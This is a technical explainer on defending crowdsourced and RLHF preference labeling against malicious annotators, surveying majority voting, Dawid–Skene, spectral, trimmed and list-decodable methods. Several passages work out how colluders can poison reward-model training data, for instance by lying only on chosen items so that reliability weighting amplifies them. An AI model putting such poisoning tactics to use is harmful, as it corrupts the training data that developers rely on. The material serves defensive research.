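Under random assignment, most malicious votes are wasted because the attacker is alone on the panel. If annotators can choose their items, two attackers can label the same item and outvote the third annotator on a panel of three. At a normal workload, the 10 malicious annotators have 450 labels between them, so they can reverse 225 items of their choice instead of 20.

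Attackers can do more damage if there is no cap on labels per item, as on a website where anyone may rate anything. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) considers attackers who label every item. If no item gets more than r honest labels, r + 1 attackers can reverse every majority, even if the honest annotators are perfect. Suppose 190 honest annotators divide their work so that each item gets five honest labels. Six attackers, about 3% of the pool, can then outvote them on every item. The number of honest annotators in the pool makes no difference, because only five of them label each item.

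Some aggregation rules can do better than a majority vote, but how much better depends on which annotators labelled which items. Jagabathula and colleagues show that k attackers can copy the labelling pattern of k honest annotators with the answers reversed, so that no rule can tell the two groups apart without outside information. This works on any set of items whose honest labels all came from at most k people, and in the worst case the rule gets at least half of the set wrong. If the same five people supplied all the honest labels on 1,000 items, five attackers can make the rule get 500 of them wrong. If the requester assigns the honest work at random, large sets with so few honest labellers are rare, and the guaranteed damage falls to about k/(2r) items, where r is the number of honest labels per item. With 10 attackers and five honest labels per item, that is one item. The real damage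 could be larger than this minimum, but Jagabathula and colleagues also describe a rule that comes within a constant factor of it when honest annotators are either perfect or guess at random.

Anthropic's crowdworkers could choose even more directly, because they wrote the prompts themselves. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says they could discuss any topic they liked. A malicious worker could therefore have spent every conversation on the same company or drug.

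### How many labels each comparison gets

In that project, the person having the conversation made each choice between two replies, so each comparison had only one label. Aggregation therefore does nothing to reduce the malicious share of the training labels, which would be 17% in the example with unequal workloads. The reward model may still average out some false labels across similar comparisons.

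Single labels are still common. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI agents, each with one vote, from the user who wrote the prompt. The dataset excludes users who spent less than a minute with the two sites, which presumably removes some careless votes but would not stop a patient attacker. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition in recognising emotions from video, provides 574 training comparisons with majority votes and 2,096 with a single annotator's choice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses three datasets with human labels, and in one of them most comparisons have a single labeller.

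With a budget of 9,000 labels, a requester can cover 9,000 different comparisons once or 3,000 comparisons three times. If the errors are random, a reward model often learns more from the wider coverage. This argument for single labels is much weaker if someone chooses the errors.

Projects that do collect several labels per item typically collect three to five. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had at least three of 16 annotators compare each pair of research reports and used the majority vote. An even number of labels, such as the four in the dataset behind *ResponseRank*, allows ties. *ResponseRank* discards ties in its experiments, so a malicious annotator can remove a comparison by turning a three-to-one result into a two-to-two tie.

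Wang and colleagues collected five judgments of each comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if those three differed too much. This deals well with one malicious outlier among the five, but it doesn't help when three are malicious and give the same false answer, because those three agree perfectly.

Much larger panels exist, mainly for images, which people can compare quickly. In the main part of the *HPSv3* (2025) dataset, 9 to 19 people who had passed a test based on the choices of 20 professional artists judged each pair of images. But the dataset also includes preferences taken directly from users of the image generator Midjourney.

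### How many labels a worse pool needs

Karger and colleagues worked out how the number of labels per item has to grow as a pool gets worse. In their model, annotator j is right with probability pⱼ on every item, and errors are independent. They measure the pool's quality by Q, the average of (2pⱼ − 1)². If some annotators are always right and the rest guess at random, Q is the share who are always right.

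If the requester knew who was guessing, they would need only one reliable annotator on each panel. A panel of ℓ people contains none with probability (1 − Q)^ℓ, and the requester then has to toss a coin, so the error rate is half that probability. With 30% reliable annotators, 11 labels per item bring the error rate below 1%. With 15%, it takes 25, so halving the share of reliable annotators roughly doubles the number of labels needed.

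A majority vote gives the guesses the same weight as the real answers. The expected lead of the right answer is then only Q, and the number of votes a majority needs grows as 1/Q². It needs about 55 labels per item when Q is 30% and about 235 when Q is 15%, so halving Q roughly quadruples the number of labels.

Karger and colleagues show that the requester can achieve the slower growth, 1/Q instead of 1/Q², without knowing in advance who is reliable. Their method estimates reliability by comparing annotators' answers on the items they share. They prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This limit holds even if the requester waits for the first answers and sends more people to the disputed items, as long as annotators are anonymous and don't come back.

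Random assignment makes each panel a fair sample of the pool, so Q applies to every item, not just the average one. It also means that two annotators who share one item rarely share another, so each comparison between annotators provides almost independent evidence. Annotators may still choose which batch of work to take, as long as the requester filled the batches at random.

The method also needs enough overlap. If each item gets ℓ labels and each annotator judges r items, it beats a majority vote only when

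(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)Q² > 1.

With three labels per item and 45 items per annotator, as in the example, Q has to be above about 0.11. With one label per item, the left-hand side is zero and no pool is good enough, because the requester has no shared items on which to compare annotators. In a test on Mechanical Turk, 28 workers judged which of two colours was closer to a third. Their quality was about 0.175. At that quality, the formula predicts that the method will beat majority voting from about five labels per item, but in the test it did so from around eight.

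The result is more informative about careless annotators than malicious ones. An annotator who is always wrong has (2p − 1)² = 1, the same as one who is always right, so the formula treats the two as equally useful. This makes sense if the requester can recognise consistent liars and reverse their answers, which is possible in the model as long as the average annotator is right more than half the time. But attackers who cooperate, or who lie only on selected items, violate the assumptions of independent errors and constant accuracy, so the number of labels that Karger and colleagues recommend no longer guarantees anything.

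### Small expert pools and large crowds

Expert pools are often small. Three PhD students labelled all the comparisons in *Omni-Reward* (2025), and seven people cast all 2,696 votes in *WorldJen* (2026), a ranking of video generators. For *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people supplied 42,235 comparisons of images of public spaces. One malicious member would have made up a third of the first pool, a seventh of the second and about 6% of the third.

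A small pool is less likely than a large one to contain a malicious person, but each malicious person makes up more of it. If each recruit has a 1% chance of being malicious, a pool of 12 has an 11% chance of containing at least one, and a pool of 200 has an 87% chance. One malicious person is 8% of the pool of 12, whereas the malicious share of the pool of 200 will almost never reach even 6%. The expected share is 1% in both pools. A requester with 12 experts will therefore probably have no problem, but has a small chance of a serious one.

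Experts are also more accurate, which partly offsets the disadvantage of a small pool. The table assumes panels of three, with honest experts 90% accurate and honest crowd annotators 75% accurate.

| Pool | Malicious members | Wrong items |
|---|---|---|
| 12 experts | 0 | 3% |
| 12 experts | 1 | 7% |
| 12 experts | 2 | 14% |
| 12 experts | 3 | 23% |
| Crowd of 200 | 0 | 16% |
| Crowd of 200 | 10 | 20% |

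With one or two malicious members, the experts still make fewer mistakes than a crowd in which everyone is honest. With three, they make more mistakes than a crowd with 10 malicious members. The experts' mistakes are also more dangerous in that case, because an attacker chose most of them.

Crowdworkers may also be cheap enough to allow larger panels. A panel of nine from the pool with 10 malicious members would be wrong about 8% of the time, which is nearly as accurate as a panel of three experts from the pool with one malicious member. But this assumes that the crowdworkers' errors are independent, which they may not be on a question about drug interactions.

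Some projects with small pools keep only the items on which the panel agrees. *Omni-Reward* discarded 15% of its items because of conflicting preferences. For its test set, *MER 2026* hired five annotators, assigned three at random to each of 1,000 items, and kept the 380 on which they reached a consensus. If the panel has to be unanimous, one malicious annotator can't get a false label into the data unless both colleagues make the same mistake. But the malicious annotator can remove items by disagreeing. One of five annotators sits on 60% of the panels, and could delete most of the comparisons in which, for example, a particular kind of answer wins. The requester would have trouble noticing because so many items are already lost to honest disagreement.

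## Rules that weight annotators by their estimated reliability

When the same annotators answer many items, a requester can give more weight to the votes of those who are usually right. This works well against people who guess or who lie all the time, but it can give worse results than a plain majority vote against colluders who answer most items correctly.

If each item has two possible answers and annotators err independently, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as Kleindessner and Awasthi explain in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018). An annotator with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, one with 70% accuracy gets 0.85, and one who guesses gets zero. An annotator with only 10% accuracy gets −2.20, so their vote counts for the answer they rejected. If one annotator with 90% accuracy picks response A and two with 70% accuracy pick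 B, A wins by 2.20 to 1.69. A then has a 62% chance of being right, assuming both responses were equally likely to be right before the votes.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The requester usually doesn't know how accurate each annotator is or which answers are right. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate both from the annotators' answers alone, and most later work builds on it.

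Their model assumes that an annotator's reliability stays the same from item to item, and that annotators make their mistakes independently of one another. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each response for each right answer. Someone who sorts email might recognise 95% of spam but also mark 20% of genuine messages as spam. Many researchers use a simpler version, the one-coin model, in which each annotator has a single accuracy. For that version, the fitting procedure is:

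1. Guess the answer to every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's accuracy as the share of their answers that match the guesses.
3. Turn the accuracies into weights and use the weighted votes to guess the answers again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

In the full procedure, called expectation–maximization, the guesses are probabilities. If A has an 80% chance of being right, an annotator who chose A gets credit for 0.8 of a match. *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) uses a version that updates the estimates after every new question, so the requester can stop paying for more votes on an item once the answer is certain enough. The procedure always converges, but sometimes to a solution that is only the best one near its starting point, so bad initial guesses can lead to a bad result.

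Weighting can help considerably even when nobody is trying to cheat. Imamura, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Analysis of Minimax Error Rate for Crowdsourcing*, tested the Dawid–Skene model on a dataset in which 39 people each labelled the same 108 pictures of birds. Majority voting got 24% of the pictures wrong, and Dawid–Skene got 16% wrong. The error rate fell less on a dataset about dog breeds (from 18.5% to 16.6%) and on one about whether one sentence implies another (from 8.1% to 7.6%).

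### Two solutions that fit equally well

If we take a solution that fits the data, reverse every estimated answer, and replace every accuracy p with 1 − p, the recorded votes are exactly as probable as before. An annotator who was estimated to be right 80% of the time is now estimated to be right 20% of the time. Kleindessner and Awasthi mention the extreme case, in which annotators who agree on everything could all be perfect or all be completely wrong.

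The requester therefore needs an assumption to choose between the two solutions, usually that annotators are better than chance on average. If at least three of them also do more than guess, the one-coin model has only one solution. But the average includes the malicious annotators. If they make up a share ε of the pool and always answer wrongly, the average accuracy is (1 − ε)p, where p is the accuracy of honest annotators. This exceeds one half only when ε is below 1 − 1/(2p), the same limit as for a majority vote.

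Counting the annotators who are better than chance works better than averaging everyone's accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators are honest and 75% accurate, and the other 40 always lie. The average accuracy is 45%, so a requester who relies on the average will choose the reversed solution, which gets the answers backwards. But 60 annotators are better than chance in the correct solution and only 40 in the reversed one, so a requester who assumes that most annotators are better than chance will choose correctly. Records of the same people's answers can thus raise the limit from one third to just below one half, provided that the liars lie consistently. At one half the count is tied, and this rule fails because of the same symmetry that defeats every voting rule.

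### Simulations with consistent liars

Imamura and colleagues simulated 100 annotators and 1,000 items with two possible answers, raising the share of adversaries from zero to 50%. Honest annotators were right about 91% of the time on average, and adversaries were wrong about as often. When each annotator labelled 100 items, majority voting got steadily worse as the share of adversaries rose. Dawid–Skene remained accurate even when nearly half the annotators were adversaries, because it could identify the adversaries and reverse their answers.

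When each annotator labelled only two or ten items, Dawid–Skene did hardly better than chance. Even at ten items each, there was only one label per item on average, so there was very little to compare. Dawid–Skene also did poorly when a few annotators did most of the work, because most of the others had labelled too few items to be judged. Imamura and colleagues improved the results by grouping annotators who behaved similarly and estimating one confusion matrix per group, which gave them many labels to judge each group by, even when its members had labelled few items. But an attacker who got into a reliable group would be treated as reliable too.

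Recognising a liar is less useful when there are more than two options, because a false answer rules out only one of them. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* gives liars negative weights and splits the credit among the options they did not choose. In one simulation, 20% of annotators always lied, 50% answered at random and 30% were always right. Choosing the most popular answer gave an average of 34.2 wrong items per trial, and negative weights cut this to 16.8. The paper also describes a "crafty" adversary who answers easy items correctly and lies on harder ones, but its experiments include only adversaries who lie whenever they know the answer.

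Burke and Klein found that weighting can also reduce accuracy. Their pool had 40 ordinary annotators with an average accuracy of 60%, five experts with 85%, and between zero and 40 adversaries who were right only 15% of the time. They weighted each annotator's vote by the share of past questions on which that annotator had agreed with the consensus. This weighting had raised accuracy from 71% to 78% in an earlier test, but its accuracy fell quickly as they added adversaries, and it became less accurate than plain majority voting when adversaries made up about 30% of the pool.

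The limit for majority votes probably explains why. On questions of average difficulty, ordinary annotators' right votes exceed their wrong ones by 20 percentage points, while adversaries' wrong votes exceed their right ones by 70. Adversaries therefore decide a vote among many annotators once they exceed about 22% of the pool, or 27% if the experts vote too. Beyond that point the consensus is usually wrong, and a rule that rewards agreement with it gives adversaries more weight than honest annotators. The weights also can't be negative, so even an adversary who is caught disagreeing with the consensus keeps some influence.

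Two of the three probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of the pool, although the results varied more from run to run. They had an advantage over the voting rules because they consulted the experts, whom the requester had identified in advance, when the answer to a question remained too uncertain.

### Colluders who are usually right

A malicious annotator who wants to control a few items has no reason to lie on the rest. Suppose ten annotators judge 1,000 items, each with two possible answers. Eight are honest and 70% accurate. The other two collude, answering 950 items correctly and giving the same wrong answer on the 50 they want to control.

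Under a plain majority vote, the colluders win a chosen item if at most four of the eight honest annotators are right. If five are right, the vote is tied and the colluders win half the time. Overall, they win about 32% of the chosen items.

Now suppose the requester knows everyone's accuracy and uses log-odds weights. Each honest annotator gets a weight of 0.85. The two colluders are right on 95% of items, so each gets 2.94, for a total of 5.89. If seven honest annotators are right and one is wrong, they lead by six votes, with a combined weight of only 5.08. The colluders therefore lose only when all eight honest annotators are right, and they win about 94% of the chosen items. The mistake is treating the colluders as independent, even though the estimates of their accuracy are correct. Two independent annotators with 95% accuracy would both be wrong on only one item in 400.

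The requester usually doesn't know the accuracies, and the fitting procedure worsens this problem. This table shows what happens if the requester starts with a majority vote and follows the four steps above, using definite guesses instead of probabilities.

| Round | Estimated honest accuracy | Estimated accuracy of colluders | Chosen items the colluders win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | – | 32% |
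| First reweighting | 71% | 93% | 74% |
| Second reweighting | 69% | 99% | 100% |

When the colluders' false answer wins on an item, the procedure counts it as correct and raises their estimated accuracy. Their weight then grows, so they win more items. By the end, their estimated accuracy reaches 100%, and the requester accepts all their answers.

The two rules make almost the same number of errors. The majority vote gets about 49 of the 1,000 items wrong, of which 16 are items the colluders chose and 33 are honest mistakes. The weighted rule gets 50 wrong, and these are exactly the 50 items the colluders chose. A requester who measures only overall accuracy would see almost no difference between the rules.

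### What agreement rates reveal

The colluders leave evidence by agreeing with each other on every item, which is more often than two independent annotators with 95% accuracy would. To see how a method can use this, let an annotator's lead be 2p − 1, where p is their accuracy. This is their rate of right answers minus their rate of wrong ones, and it is 0.4 for the honest annotators and 0.9 for the colluders. If two annotators with leads a and b err independently, they agree with probability (1 + ab)/2.

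| Pair | Expected agreement if errors are independent | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest annotators | 58% | 58% |
| One honest annotator and one colluder | 68% | 68% |
| Two colluders | 90.5% | 100% |

Many methods work from such a table of agreement rates without first guessing the answers. If all errors are independent, doubling each rate and subtracting one gives the product of the two annotators' leads. A table of such products has rank one. Spectral methods find the leads whose products come closest to these converted rates, and requesters can also use the result as a starting point for Dawid–Skene. Each product stays the same if both leads change sign, so spectral methods leave the same choice between a solution and its reverse.

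Kleindessner and Awasthi allow some pairs to agree more or less often than independence would imply. If any three annotators do err independently, one can calculate their leads, because the square of a's lead is ab × ac / bc. The other annotators' leads follow from these three, and any agreement that the leads don't explain is a sign of shared errors. But nobody knows which annotators are independent. In the example, the table is also consistent with the colluders always being right and the honest annotators, with an accuracy of 68%, sharing some of their mistakes. The reweighting procedure reached this solution.

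To rule out such alternatives, Kleindessner and Awasthi assume that at least n/2 + 2 of the n annotators, or seven out of ten, err independently and are better than chance. Eight annotators meet this condition under the true explanation, but only the two colluders do under the false one. Kleindessner and Awasthi prove that under this assumption the leads have only one solution, even if everyone else colludes perfectly. With 200 annotators, up to 98 could be malicious. They also construct a case in which exactly half of the annotators are reliable and two different solutions fit equally well.

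The limit of 98 covers everyone whose errors are not independent, including honest annotators. If 60 honest annotators share a misconception, such as that long and friendly answers are better, the limit leaves room for only 38 malicious ones.

The proof also assumes very accurate agreement rates. Under the false explanation, honest annotators would agree 56.5% of the time if they were independent, compared with the 58% observed. An agreement rate measured on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so data from a single pair can't reliably distinguish the two rates. The guaranteed bound on the error in the estimated accuracies shrinks only with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates, so halving that bound can take 256 times as many shared items.

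Once the requester has found the shared errors, they can give the suspected colluders no weight. The eight honest annotators then get about 13% of the items wrong, both among the chosen items and among the rest, where the colluders' correct answers used to help. Total errors rise from 50 to about 126 per 1,000 items. Excluding the colluders reduces errors on the chosen items but makes the data less accurate overall, so a requester who tunes the system for average accuracy may decide to keep the colluders.

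### Trimming the estimates

*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) also starts from the table of agreement rates, but applies the idea behind the trimmed mean to it. The method makes one estimate of an annotator's lead from each colleague, by dividing the pair's adjusted agreement rate by the colleague's own lead. It discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats the calculation with the new leads. In the example, comparison with each honest colleague gives a colluder a lead of 0.36/0.4, or 0.9, while comparison with the other colluder gives 1/0.9, or 1.11. The method discards this last estimate, which is above the maximum possible lead of one.

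The method assumes that most annotators follow the one-coin model, and the number of adversaries it can tolerate depends on how many annotators share items with one another. Kleindessner and Awasthi's guarantee requires a dense table, in which most pairs of annotators share items, and large projects rarely have one. If the requester instead assigns work at random, Ma and Olshevsky's guarantee holds only up to a malicious share of roughly 1/(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of annotators. This limit falls toward zero as n grows, but so slowly that it is still about 16% with ten billion annotators.

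This guarantee is about estimating the leads accurately, but the disguise example shows that accurate estimates are not enough. The method would correctly find that the colluders are right 95% of the time. A log-odds vote would then give each of them a weight of 2.94, and they would again win 94% of the chosen items.

### Beyond one half with one trusted annotator

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* makes the strongest claim, that its method can in principle tolerate up to M − K² adversaries among M annotators choosing from K possible answers. The exact limit is one lower, because the method assumes more than K² honest annotators. With two possible answers, five honest annotators would be enough in a pool of 200, even if the other 195 were malicious.

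A confusion matrix has K² entries. If honest annotators err independently, each one's agreement rates are a combination of at most K² basic patterns, however many honest annotators there are. Once there are more than K² honest annotators, their rows in the table become partly predictable from one another. The method looks for annotators whose rows are related in this way and divides the pool into two groups.

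This division doesn't require the honest group to be the larger one, but the method still has to identify which group is honest. If it assumes the majority is honest, it can tolerate malicious annotators in at most half the pool. To tolerate more, the requester has to know one annotator who is certainly honest and choose the group that contains that person. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proposes that the requester personally check some items instead.

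The method combines the answers of the group it considers malicious into those of a single artificial annotator, who votes alongside the honest ones. This removes the group's advantage in numbers but keeps any useful information in its answers. In the disguise example, a single vote with a weight of 2.94 would still win 45% of the chosen items, compared with 94% for two such votes.

This table compares the limits for two pools, assuming two possible answers. Ma and Olshevsky's formula strictly holds only for very large pools, so the percentages it gives are rough.

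| Method | What it requires | Malicious annotators tolerated out of 200 | Out of 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | At least n/2 + 2 independent annotators, and a dense table | 98 (49%) | 3,198 (just under 50%) |
| Ma and Olshevsky | A one-coin majority, and random assignment | about 30% | about 23% |
| *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* | Five honest annotators, one of whom the requester can identify | 195 (97.5%) | 6,395 (99.9%) |

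The last row has the weakest support. Its figure follows from the structure of the agreement table, but the paper leaves the theoretical analysis for future work, so there is no proof that the method will find the right groups. The figure also assumes that adversaries can't see the honest answers.

### Tests with colluding adversaries

Ma and Olshevsky compared their method with twelve others on 17 public datasets, to which they added simulated adversaries. Their method did best on all but one dataset, whose ordinary annotators appeared to be unreliable themselves. On several of the larger datasets, it was the only method that still worked when about half of all annotators were adversaries, far more than its guarantee covers. Without added adversaries, other methods did better on some datasets, so protecting against an attack can reduce accuracy when there is none.

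In their simulations with artificial data, the most damaging adversaries gave the right answer somewhat less than half the time, coordinated closely, and shared items with many other annotators. An attacker could share items with many others by annotating a lot of them, which is possible in real projects because some annotators do much more work than others.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* reports tests against colluders who behave more like those in the disguise example. The simulation had 60 annotators and 5,000 items with three possible answers, and each annotator answered about a fifth of the items. The adversaries agreed on a wrong answer for half of the items and answered the rest correctly. As their share increased, the accuracy of Dawid–Skene fell quickly to about 50%, which is what we would expect if their wrong answer were chosen for every item they attacked. Majority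 voting declined more slowly and was more accurate than Dawid–Skene until half of the annotators were adversaries.

In a second version, the adversaries imitated honest annotators, including their mistakes, on the items they did not attack. Dawid–Skene now tolerated them until they made up about 20% of annotators. Beyond that it was the least accurate method, again worse than majority voting. Ma and Olshevsky's method lost accuracy against these adversaries. The new method remained accurate against both kinds. On six real datasets with added adversaries, its version with one trusted annotator was usually the most accurate.

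However, the new method failed to detect the imitators when they attacked only a small share of the items, and it put all the annotators into one group. This may be because colluding on a few items barely raises the rate at which annotators agree. Two colluders who lie on 5% of items agree 9.5 percentage points more often than independent annotators with the same accuracy would, but if they lie on only 1% of items, the excess is two points. An attacker who cares about one company or one drug may need to lie on far less than 1% of items, and the collusion would then barely show in the agreement rates.

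## What can be recovered when most annotators are malicious

When at least half of a pool of annotators is malicious, a requester can't tell from the answers alone which part of the pool to believe. The requester can still either accept a short list of candidate answers, one of which is right, or use a few judgments from a trusted source to choose from that list.

Both approaches assume that a share α of the annotators is reliable and assume nothing about the rest, who may be malicious, careless or mistaken. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) mentions a survey question on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. More than 60% of respondents confidently gave the wrong answer (the capital is Harrisburg).

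### A list that contains the right answer

Suppose that 50 of 200 annotators are honest and never make mistakes, and that everyone judges every item. The honest annotators then form a group of 50 with identical answers. The other 150 can form three more groups of 50, each agreeing on its own set of false answers. The requester can't tell which group is honest, but can list all four sets of answers and be sure that one of them is right. There can't be a fifth set because the four groups already include all 200 annotators. In general, if a fraction α of the annotators is honest, the list has at most 1/α entries.

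*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this approach, known as list-decodable learning, for noisy data. Malicious annotators barely change the result if their answers are similar to the honest ones. If their answers are very different, they form a separate cluster, which the algorithm can turn into its own entry on the list.

For estimating a mean, "Learning from Untrusted Data" proves that a list of about 1/α candidates includes one within roughly σ√(ln(2/α)/α) of the truth, where α is the fraction of the data that is honest and σ is the standard deviation of the honest data. Ignoring a constant factor, this error is 1.7σ when half of the data is honest and 5.5σ when a tenth is. An error this large makes the method useless for a single rating, but the method can help when each data point consists of many numbers. If every annotator scores 1,000 items,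 for example, one honest annotator's scores are typically about 32σ (σ√1,000) from the honest average, which is much larger than either of those errors.

A longer list can be more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a fraction α of the data is good and follows a bell curve, a list of about exp(ln²(1/α)/τ²) candidates includes one within τ standard deviations of the true mean. The list can't be any shorter, except for a constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and 25% of the data is good, getting within half a standard deviation takes about 2,200 candidates, and getting within a tenth takes about 10⁸³.

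### Choosing from the list

A developer can't train a model on four contradictory sets of answers, so someone has to choose one. In semi-verified learning, which Charikar and colleagues introduced in the same paper, the requester has a few verified data points to choose with, in addition to a large untrusted dataset. The number of verified points needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. In the best case, each verified answer rules out half of the remaining candidates, so two answers are enough for a list of four and ten for a list of about 1,000. The requester needs more if the candidates differ on only a few items or if the verified judgments are noisy.

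Verified data can't make up for an inaccurate list. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in typical semi-verified results depends on α and usually doesn't shrink as the number of clean samples grows. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using their longer lists, which require more verified points. In the example above, with constants set to one, they would need about 31 verified points for an error of half a standard deviation and 19,000 for a tenth of a standard deviation. If each point consists of d numbers, averaging verified points alone would take about d/τ² of them for an error of τ standard deviations. The untrusted data therefore helps only if d is greater than about 8 in the first case and 190 in the second.

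The guarantees are also much weaker for some tasks than for others. For sorting items into two classes with a linear rule, Charikar and colleagues describe their own bound as essentially vacuous. Ignoring constants, it limits the loss (a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions) to at most 1/√α above the best possible loss, and 1/√α is always at least one. A model that gives each class a 50% chance for every item has a loss of only 0.69. Developers train Bradley–Terry reward models with the same loss function, so this general result guarantees very little about them.

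### Many annotators and one manager

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, by the same three researchers, has a stronger result for ratings. In it, n annotators rate m items, each with a true quality between 0 and 1. A share α of the annotators is reliable, meaning they agree with the manager on average and make independent errors. They may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they put the items in roughly the same order. The other annotators may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The manager wants to select the best share β of the items, such as the best half of a set of chatbot responses. The selected items may be worse than the true best ones by at most τ on average.

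The procedure has five steps:

1. The requester gives each annotator about k items at random.
2. For each annotator, an algorithm chooses a set of βm items that they would probably rate highest, including items they never saw.
3. When all the annotators have finished, the manager rates about k₀ random items.
4. The algorithm scores each annotator's set by the manager's ratings of the items in it, and keeps the αn sets with the highest scores.
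5. It averages these sets and uses the averages as probabilities to draw a final selection, which it checks against a second batch of the manager's ratings.

The second step is the hard one, because two annotators rarely rate the same items. If each rates 50 out of 10,000, a pair shares a quarter of an item on average. The algorithm therefore has to fit all the sets at once rather than compare annotators in pairs. It limits how many different patterns the whole table may contain (technically, by capping its nuclear norm). Reliable annotators can all have nearly the same set, so they satisfy this limit easily and fill in each other's gaps. Every set has the same size, so an annotator can't gain influence by giving top ratings to half of all items when only a tenth are good.

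The manager's ratings resemble gold questions, as the conference reviewers of *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* pointed out. But the manager rates items after the annotators have finished, so attackers can't recognise the checked items and behave well only on those.

### How much work the procedure takes

With a 99% chance of success, the procedure needs

k ≥ C₁ · (m/n) / (βα³τ⁴)

ratings from each annotator and

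k₀ ≥ C₂ · ln(1/(αβτ)) / (βτ²)

from the manager, where C₁ and C₂ are constants.

The manager's work doesn't grow with the number of annotators, n, because the pool can hold at most 1/α separate groups of size αn for the manager to choose between, however large n is. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy of the choice depends on how many items the manager samples, not on how many there are. The factor 1/β appears because only a share β of the sampled items falls in any one candidate set.

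Each annotator's workload stays the same if the numbers of items and annotators grow together, because each item still gets about k ratings, of which αk are reliable. The number of mistakes may grow with the project, since the guarantee only limits the average loss of quality. One reviewer found the result unsurprising for this reason, and noted that a constant number of ratings would not be enough if the probability of error had to approach zero as the project grew.

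This table sets both constants to one and assumes as many items as annotators.

| Share selected (β) | Allowed error (τ) | Ratings per annotator, α = 0.5 | Ratings per annotator, α = 0.1 | Manager's ratings, α = 0.5 | Manager's ratings, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 10,000 | 1,250,000 | 150 | 230 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 160,000 | 20,000,000 | 740 | 1,060 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 800,000 | 100,000,000 | 5,300 | 6,900 |

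If the reliable share falls from one half to one tenth, each annotator has to do 125 times as much work, but the manager only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much. The formula for the annotators' work also sets a minimum pool size. Nobody can rate more items than there are, so k can't exceed m, and n must therefore be at least C₁/(βα³τ⁴). Even the easiest case in the table needs 10,000 annotators, more than the 6,400 in NVIDIA's pool. Another reviewer wrote that the bound "seems impractical even if all constants are 1/2".

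The true constants could change these numbers a great deal in either direction. The paper never gives a value for C₁. For the manager, one step of the proof uses a constant of 192, so with a 1% chance of failure, that step alone needs about 57,500 ratings in the easiest case, compared with 150 in the table. But the proof only shows that this many ratings are enough, and far fewer might work. According to *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, the manager's bound is close to the best possible in its dependence on β and τ, while the annotators' bound probably isn't. The paper suggests that the true requirement might be ln(1/α)/(min(α, β)τ²) ratings per annotator. In the easiest case, again ignoring constants, that would be about 35 ratings when half of the pool is reliable and 580 when a tenth is.

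Honest annotators' mistakes further increase the number of ratings needed. To reach the same final error, the bound requires about five times as many ratings per annotator when honest annotators are 75% accurate as when they are perfect, and 81 times as many when they are 60% accurate. The requester also has to know α in advance, and if they guess too high, they will average some malicious annotators' sets into the result.

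### When one annotator in a thousand is reliable

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small the reliable share can be if there is no shortage of annotators. Each annotator answers r randomly chosen yes-or-no items, and the requester knows the right answers to a few other items, also chosen at random. If reliable annotators have accuracy p, the requester can recover almost all the answers when

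α > 1/(2p)^r.

| Items per annotator (r) | Reliable share needed if p = 100% | If p = 90% | If p = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 44% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

If each annotator judges one item, the malicious share must stay below 1 − 1/(2p), which is the limit for a majority vote. If each judges ten items and reliable annotators make no mistakes, recovery requires only that more than one in 1,024 annotators be reliable.

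Suppose each annotator answers two items, and 30% of annotators are reliable and never wrong. Any pair of items has four possible answer patterns: yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no. Among the annotators who judged a given pair, at least 30% gave the right pattern. The four patterns' shares add up to 100%, so at least one pattern has a share of 25% or less, and the requester can rule it out. If exactly 25% of annotators were reliable, the malicious ones could make all four patterns equally common, and the data would contain no information about the right answers.

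If yes–no is ruled out for two items, a yes for the first means the second must be yes too. Across all its pairs, every item therefore has one answer that would settle at least half of the other items. The algorithm first guesses that each item has the opposite answer and checks this guess against some verified answers. If they all match, the guess is right for nearly every item. If one doesn't match, that item must have the answer that settles at least half of the others. The algorithm then repeats the process on the remaining items.

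The number of verified answers the requester needs grows as 4^r divided by the share of wrong answers they can accept, and doesn't depend on the number of items. For 10% wrong answers, that is about 160 when r is 2 and 10 million when r is 10, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A slower method needs only a few hundred when r is 10. Both methods require roughly n^r annotators for n items, because enough people must judge every combination of r items. For 3,000 items, that is nine million annotators when r is 2 and about 6 × 10³⁴ when r is 10.

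### Removing annotators after each check

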